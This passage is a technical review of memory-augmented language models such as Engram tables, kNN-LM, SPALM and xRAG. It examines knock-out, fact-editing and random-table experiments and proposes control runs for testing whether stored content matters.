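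These differences are small compared with the collapse on factual benchmarks, though the comparison is loose because the benchmarks and measures differ. Suppression mainly damages factual recall, whereas retraining shows gains of similar size for knowledge and for working with a given text. The two results are compatible because a model trained without memory has to store facts in its other parameters, and largely succeeds, while a model trained with memory can leave many of those facts in the tables and so has no substitute when they are removed.

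Cheng and colleagues also found that the hidden states at layer 5 of the Engram model were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the model without memory. They suggest that the lookup saves the early layers from assembling familiar phrases, which leaves more layers for other work. This could explain the gains on reasoning tasks, but a test that only switches the memory off would not detect this effect.

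Disabling the memory at random for part of training could reduce the mismatch in such a test, because the network would learn to work both with and without it. That would change the model, so it can help only people who plan for explanations before they train it.

### Changing what the memory contains

Switching memory off shows that a model depends on it, but some of the resulting errors could come from disturbing the model in general. Changing the stored content is a more specific test, because the experimenter can predict which new answer the model should give. A kNN-LM entry contains a readable token that can be replaced, whereas Engram-style tables hold only vectors, so a person has to calculate the change.

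*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this. One test case changes the model's answer about the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The model first writes several ways of asking for her mother tongue. An optimisation then finds a vector that, when added to the memory's output at the last token of her name, makes the model answer "English". Finally, the method spreads this change over the stored vectors for the two-, three- and four-token sequences that end at that token, such as her name with the word before it.

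Several facts may share a vector, so the method solves for all the changes together:

$$\min_U\;\lVert AU-B\rVert^2+\sum_j\lambda_j\lVert u_j\rVert^2.$$

Each row of $A$ records which stored vectors one wording uses, $B$ holds the required changes to the memory's output, and $U$ holds the changes $u_j$ to the stored vectors. The penalty $\lambda_j$ is larger for short and common sequences, because many unrelated texts contain them too. All other parameters stay fixed.

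After 2,000 such edits, the model ranked the new answer above the old one on 99.5 percent of the edited prompts, up from 9.5 percent. On rewordings the method had not used, the share rose from 11.2 to 97.0 percent. For questions about other subjects, the model ranked the correct original answer higher 85.2 percent of the time, down from 86.8 percent.

These percentages come from comparing the scores of two given answers. Cai and colleagues also had the model write its own answers to questions that combine several facts. With step-by-step reasoning, it gave the revised answer in 37 percent of cases that needed two facts and 15 percent of those that needed four. This was better than every other editing method they tried, but far below 97 percent. Changing stored vectors reliably changes which answer the model scores higher, but it less reliably changes what the model writes when it has to use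 the fact.

In the test most useful for explanation, Cai and colleagues took 5,850 prompts on which the edited model preferred the new answer. For each prompt, they disabled only the changes related to its fact, an average of fewer than five out of 9,253. The model went back to preferring the old answer on 5,228 prompts (89 percent). When they disabled the same number of randomly chosen changes instead, it did not go back to the old answer on any prompt.

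Disabling a change restores the vector that the model trained with, so this test largely avoids the problem of an unfamiliar state. The random control is weaker than it looks, because a changed vector has an effect only if the prompt contains its token sequence, and the prompt will rarely contain the sequence for a randomly chosen vector. A stricter control would add a random change of the same size to the vectors that the prompt uses. If the model then kept the new answer, the content of the edit would matter, not just the disturbance to those vectors.

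The experiment also gives an estimate of ordinary computing noise. After the edits, the model gave wrong answers to 44 questions about other subjects that it had previously answered correctly, even though these questions used none of the edited vectors. Cai and colleagues suggest that small rounding differences may have reversed the order of close scores. The same noise could affect any of the interventions above, so it makes sense to run the unchanged model twice and count the predictions that differ.

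All these edits were on LongCat-Flash-Lite, which adds its memory without a gate, so they can't test whether gate values explain anything. They also don't show that the original fact was in the edited vectors. Another method, which edits the model's expert networks and leaves the memory alone, made the model prefer the new answer on 99.1 percent of the edited prompts, though it did much worse on rewordings. Since editing either place can insert "English", a successful edit is weak evidence about where the model kept "French". To find that out, a researcher would have to remove the original vectors for Darrieux's name and see whether the model stops preferring "French".

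## Checking whether the stored content matters or only the added pathway

Suppressing Engram's memory output ruined the model's recall of facts, so the trained model depends on the module, but it may not be using it as a memory. A lookup module also adds parameters, gives recent tokens a second route into the network, and may smooth the predictions. Later layers can learn to rely on any of these effects, and switching the module off removes all of them at once.

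In *Evaluating Compressed Memory* (2026), Oh, Jwa and colleagues measured how large such an effect can be. They used xRAG, which compresses a document into a single vector that a language model reads as if it were an input token. A small trained network, the projector, produces the vector. They trained one projector on real documents and another on an input that was the same for every document, and left the language model frozen.

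| Vector given to the language model | F1 on 979 questions about scientific papers |
|---|---|
| None (set to zero) | 6.82 |
| From the constant input | 12.54 |
| From the document | 19.98 |

Zeroing the document vector lowers performance by 13.2 points, but only 7.4 of those points depend on what the document contains. A vector with no information about the document provides the other 5.7.

The constant vector may help by improving the style of the answers. In a separate test on TriviaQA, Oh and colleagues gave xRAG passages that belonged to other questions. F1 rose from 19.4 without a passage to 24.8, but the share of outputs containing a correct answer stayed at about 57 percent. F1 penalises extra words, so the wrong passages probably made the answers more concise but not more often correct. With the passage retrieved for the question, F1 was 29.9 and the share rose to 66 percent.

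A model can also depend on a memory yet perform worse than if it had been trained without it. On a task about generated stories, zeroing the memory raised the loss of each of four systems by more than 6 nats. But comparison models trained without that memory had a lower loss than all four systems with their memory intact. None of the four did well on the task, so this may be less common in models that work well.

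### An image model that depends on its lookup

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?*, ran the most direct tests of this question on an Engram module. In their image generator, an encoder turns each image into a 16-by-16 grid of tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096, and a 24-layer transformer predicts the tokens one at a time, row by row. Four of the layers have an Engram module, which looks up the last two and the last three image tokens.

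They scored the images with FID, the Fréchet Inception distance. An image classifier turns real and generated images into feature vectors, and FID compares the two sets:

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average feature vectors of the real and generated images, and $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are their covariance matrices. A lower FID is better. FID is higher when there are fewer generated images, so scores from 10,000 images can't be compared with scores from 50,000. The main Engram model scores 4.89 with 10,000 images and 2.43 with 50,000.

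Engram didn't improve the images. Wang and colleagues trained seven versions with similar parameter counts, split differently between the transformer and the tables. All seven had a worse FID than the plain transformer's 2.02. They then fixed the gate of one trained version at several values, using 10,000 images for each value.

| Gate | FID |
|---|---|
| 0 (no memory) | 115.09 |
| 0.10 | 4.49 |
| 0.25 | 4.52 |
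| Learned | 4.89 |
| 0.50 | 4.92 |
| 0.75 | 6.30 |
| 1 | 6.53 |

Setting the gate to zero severely degrades the images. The difference in sample size can't explain a gap between 115 and 2.02, so most of the damage must come from removing a component that this network came to depend on during training, and that a network trained without Engram doesn't need.

A constant gate of 0.10 does at least as well as the learned gate, which suggests that adjusting the gate from token to token brings little or no benefit here. Wang and colleagues also argue that giving a genuine retriever's output more weight should improve results, but this doesn't follow, because even a correct addition can be too large. If the right correction to a hidden state is one unit long and the memory vector is ten units long, the best gate is 0.1, however specific the content. The sweep is therefore good evidence about the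 gate but provides little evidence about what the rows contain.

### Replacing what the lookup reads

To test whether the stored content matters, Wang and colleagues had the model process 2,000 sequences that it had generated earlier. They changed only the tokens that went into the hash function, or the table itself, and compared the resulting predictions with the model's normal ones using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical.

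| What the lookup used | KL from normal prediction | Average rank of the normal top token | Overlap of the five most probable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched tokens | 0.215 | 4.5 | 63% |
| Adversarial tokens | 0.216 | 4.6 | 63% |
| Random tokens | 0.321 | 6.1 | 61% |
| The same row for every lookup | 2.27 | 293 | 19% |
| A table of random numbers | 4.03 | 1,314 | 1% |

The paper defines the replacement tokens inconsistently. According to the abstract, the matched, adversarial and random tokens all come from images of the same class, such as goldfish. In the experimental section, matched tokens come from the same class and adversarial tokens from a different one, while random tokens aren't defined further. The second version makes more sense, since the first would leave no clear difference between matched and adversarial tokens. The paper also refers to six conditions but reports five.

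The paper also overstates two results. It calls the first three conditions "statistically indistinguishable", but it reports no significance test for this comparison, and random tokens changed the prediction about one and a half times as much as matched ones. It describes the damage from the last two conditions as two to three orders of magnitude larger, which is roughly true of the ranks, but the KL divergence is only 11 and 19 times as large.

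The solid result is that tokens from the right class of image were no better than tokens from the wrong class. Wang and colleagues conclude that the lookup doesn't select content, but Engram was designed to look up short sequences, not classes. With 4,096 tokens there are almost 17 million possible pairs, and another goldfish image will seldom have the same pair at the same place, so tokens from either class mostly fetch the wrong rows. A similar test in language would replace "Princess of Wales" with three words from another article about royalty, and then with three from an article about football. If both did equal damage, it would show only that the table doesn't store topics.

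The matched condition also changed more than a third of the five most probable tokens, so the model's predictions depend on which rows it gets. However, KL divergence can't show whether the usual rows improved those predictions or only changed them.

### Training with a table of random numbers

In the most informative experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a new model whose table held random numbers throughout. The rest of the network could adapt to this table, which avoids the problem of an unfamiliar state. FID on 50,000 images was slightly worse, at 2.53 compared with 2.43 for the learned table. The Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier recognises the images confidently and finds many different classes, improved from 259 with the learned table to 285 with the random one. They conclude that most of Engram's benefit comes from the added pathway and that the learned content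 is a small refinement.

The experiment shows that learning the table's contents made little difference to this model. But a frozen random table still carries information. The lookup always returns the same random numbers for a given pair of tokens, so the trained layers after it can learn to identify the pair from those numbers. The comparison therefore tests learned rows against arbitrary codes for the recent tokens, not whether the model needs a memory at all or only the added pathway. A constant vector, like the one in the xRAG experiment, would be a better test of that.

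The claim about the pathway's benefit also lacks a baseline. Wang and colleagues compare the 0.10 worsening with random numbers to the collapse at a gate of zero, but that collapse measures how much the trained model depends on the pathway. Measuring the benefit would require a comparison with a transformer of the same width trained without Engram, which they don't report. The plain transformer that scored 2.02 is wider, with hidden states of 768 numbers instead of 640.

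If the narrower transformer scored 2.60 on its own, the pathway with random numbers would have improved it by 0.07 and the learned table by another 0.10, so content would account for more than half of the benefit. If it scored 3.50, the pathway would account for nearly all of it. The published results fit either case. The 0.10 difference could also be partly chance, since the comparison has only one score for each kind of table.

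### Whether the result carries over to language

A language model probably uses its table differently from an image model. "Princess of Wales" almost always refers to one of the same few people, so a fixed vector for the phrase can hold facts about them. A pair of image tokens might describe two patches of fur or sky, and there may be little to store beyond how they look. FID also doesn't test factual knowledge. The image model's tables are small too. At the default size of 36,715 rows, about 457 possible pairs share each row, which leaves little room for content specific to one pair.

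Engram improved on a language model with the same number of parameters, but made the image model worse. But a pathway isn't always useful in language either. In the smaller of Vollmer's two models, where the gates had closed, deleting the whole table raised the loss on ordinary prose from 0.78110 to 0.78123 bits per byte.

Some language experiments keep the pathway the same and vary the table. Cheng and colleagues attached Engram tables ranging from about 258,000 to 10 million rows to the same transformer, and validation loss fell steadily as the tables grew. If the model needed only a second route for information, extra rows shouldn't have helped. But a larger table also has fewer collisions, which gives each phrase a more distinctive code, and a larger table of random numbers would have the same advantage.

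Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Grafting*, come closer to testing whether the stored content matters. They run an existing language model on three million common sequences of two to four tokens and store its hidden state at the last token of each. They then train a smaller model with these vectors as a frozen table, using an ordinary Engram table for sequences that aren't in the frozen one. They built tables for the same sequences from three source models and trained the same small model with each.

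| Memory | Average score on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 45.62 |
| Ordinary Engram, learned | 45.03 |
| Frozen table from GLM-4.7-Flash | 45.83 |
| Frozen table from DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 46.42 |
| Frozen table from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 46.98 |

Because the pathway is the same in the last three rows, the differences between them must come from the vectors or from chance. About half of the gap between the GLM and Qwen tables comes from one benchmark, BoolQ. In another experiment, the researchers changed only the layer of the source model that supplied the vectors. Vectors from a middle layer reduced the training loss most, and some from deeper layers increased it. Together, these results make it likely that the vectors' contents matter.

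The experiments don't show that the useful content is knowledge about the phrases. Many of the GLM vectors point in nearly the same direction, so the GLM table may do worse because its vectors are hard to tell apart. The experiments lack the obvious comparison, a table of random vectors, which would be very distinct but contain no knowledge. They do show that the memory changes the model's output scores, but a harmful or meaningless vector would change them too.

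For individual facts, the evidence that content matters is more direct. EngramEdit showed that editing stored vectors can change a model's answer about the edited fact. *User as Engram* (2026) wrote facts about a user into the rows of a small language model, and used random vectors as a control. With random vectors, the correct answer never came first. But even a vector calculated to point towards the answer succeeded only 6 percent of the time, because the gate suppressed it.

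The evidence that stored content matters is therefore stronger for language than for images. But none of these language results comes from a model trained with frozen random rows, so they can't show how much of Engram's average improvement depends on the learned content of its rows.

### How much of kNN-LM's gain needs the datastore

kNN-LM raises the same question in a sharper form, because it improves predictions even when its datastore holds only the base model's own training text. In *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, Xu, Alon and Neubig looked for the reason by replacing parts of the method one at a time. Their base model has 268 million parameters, and its datastore has nearly 150 million entries.

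They started with the key vector, which comes from an earlier point in the last layer than the vector the base model predicts from. To test whether this second representation of the context was enough without the datastore, they trained a second output layer on it, with one embedding for each token in the vocabulary, and kept the rest of the model frozen. They then mixed the second layer's predictions with the base model's, just as kNN-LM mixes in its neighbours. The table compares this with several other ways of adding a second prediction.

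| What they mixed with the base model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.75 |
| A copy of the model trained until it nearly memorised its training text | 21.73 |
| A second output layer on the base model's usual vector | 20.69 |
| A second output layer on the earlier vector | 20.35 |
| kNN-LM's neighbours | 19.10 |
| Another model of the same design from a different random start | 18.94 |

Xu and colleagues found that the second output layer on the earlier vector lowers the base model's perplexity by 6.5 percent without looking anything up, which is 55 percent of kNN-LM's improvement.

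The other two factors are approximate search and temperature. Using approximate instead of exact search improved performance by about 2.6 percent. It helped most with words that appear in many different contexts, while exact search worked better for predictable words such as "Francisco". Tuning the temperature improved performance by up to 3.7 percent. These percentages can't be added to explain the whole gain, because they come from different comparisons. In the standard setting, the default temperature was already close to the best, so tuning it explains almost none of the gain there.

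The rest of the improvement seems to need the stored contexts. Adding entries to the datastore lowered perplexity, which was still falling almost linearly when the datastore reached full size. Giving the second output layer up to nine embeddings per token, instead of one, didn't help. The near-memorised copy of the model hardly helped, so better recall of the training text isn't a sufficient explanation either.

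In the last row of the table, a second network with no datastore improved perplexity slightly more than retrieval did, so beating a plain base model doesn't by itself show that the stored content matters. But a group of four models predicted better when kNN-LM's neighbours replaced one of the four, which suggests that retrieval isn't just another way of averaging two models.

#### What this means for a neighbour list

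This weakens the claim that the prediction improved *because* the datastore contained a similar passage, but it doesn't change how much the neighbours contributed. If kNN-LM's neighbours contributed 0.175 to the probability of "Boeing", that figure holds regardless of what another model might have done.

Suppose the base model gives a word a probability of 0.10, kNN-LM gives it 0.30, and the base model with a second output layer gives it 0.25. Retrieval raises the natural log probability by 1.10, but the second output layer raises it by 0.92 without any neighbours, so only the remaining 0.18 is specific to retrieval. At another word, the second layer might gain nothing. The 55 percent is an average over a whole text and can't be used to adjust the gain for each prediction, which requires running both models on the same words.

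A list of neighbour tokens without their distances also leaves out most of what made the neighbours useful. Xu and colleagues tried using the search only to choose which tokens to include, and took the scores from the base model instead of from the distances. This lowered perplexity by at most 0.5, a small part of the reduction that full kNN-LM achieves.

SPALM may be more exposed to this problem than kNN-LM because it finds its neighbours with a separate, fully trained language model. The neighbours add information from a second network's encoding of the context as well as stored text, and a second network is useful by itself.

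### Controls for a token-level language model

For an Engram-style model, four training runs with the same transformer and training text would distinguish between these explanations. The losses are invented.

| Run | What the pathway receives | Loss | What an improvement on the row above would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | nothing | 3.00 | – |
| Constant | one learned vector, the same everywhere | 2.98 | the added parameters or a fixed shift help |
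| Random table | frozen random rows, chosen by the usual lookup | 2.92 | a code for the recent tokens helps |
| Learned table | trained rows | 2.85 | the learned contents help |

In this example the memory improves the loss by 0.15, and learned content accounts for 0.07 of that. If switching the memory off in the last model raised its loss to 3.60, the increase would be five times the memory's real benefit. If the random and learned tables did equally well, the rows would only be serving as labels, and there would be no reason to search them for facts. The random rows should be about as long as the trained ones, so that a difference in length isn't mistaken for a difference in content. Each run also needs repeating from several random starts, because gaps this small can arise by chance.

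SPALM needs a different substitute because its memory consists of tokens. The model that encodes its contexts can also predict the next token, so a researcher could train SPALM with that model's four most probable tokens in place of the neighbours. Any drop in performance would measure what the stored text adds, and if there were none, the benefit would come from the encoding model and the datastore would be unnecessary. For kNN-LM, the second output layer already serves as this control.

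These runs measure a model's average behaviour. To test a single prediction, a researcher can swap the neighbours in the trained model. For example, SPALM retrieves "Warren" four times at the position after "Elizabeth". The researcher can replace these neighbours with those from 100 other positions in turn, keeping the gate fixed at its original value. The retrieved content mattered for that prediction if the original neighbours give "Warren" a higher probability than nearly all of the replacements do, but not if arbitrary neighbours do about as well.

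It helps to draw half of the replacements from positions where the next word is also a surname, because in SPALM a near match such as "Sanders" could also raise the probability of "Warren". If the other surnames help nearly as much as "Warren", the memory supplied the type of word, and the name itself came from the local context. For Engram, the replacements would be rows from other phrases of similar frequency, and the effect would be measured on later words.
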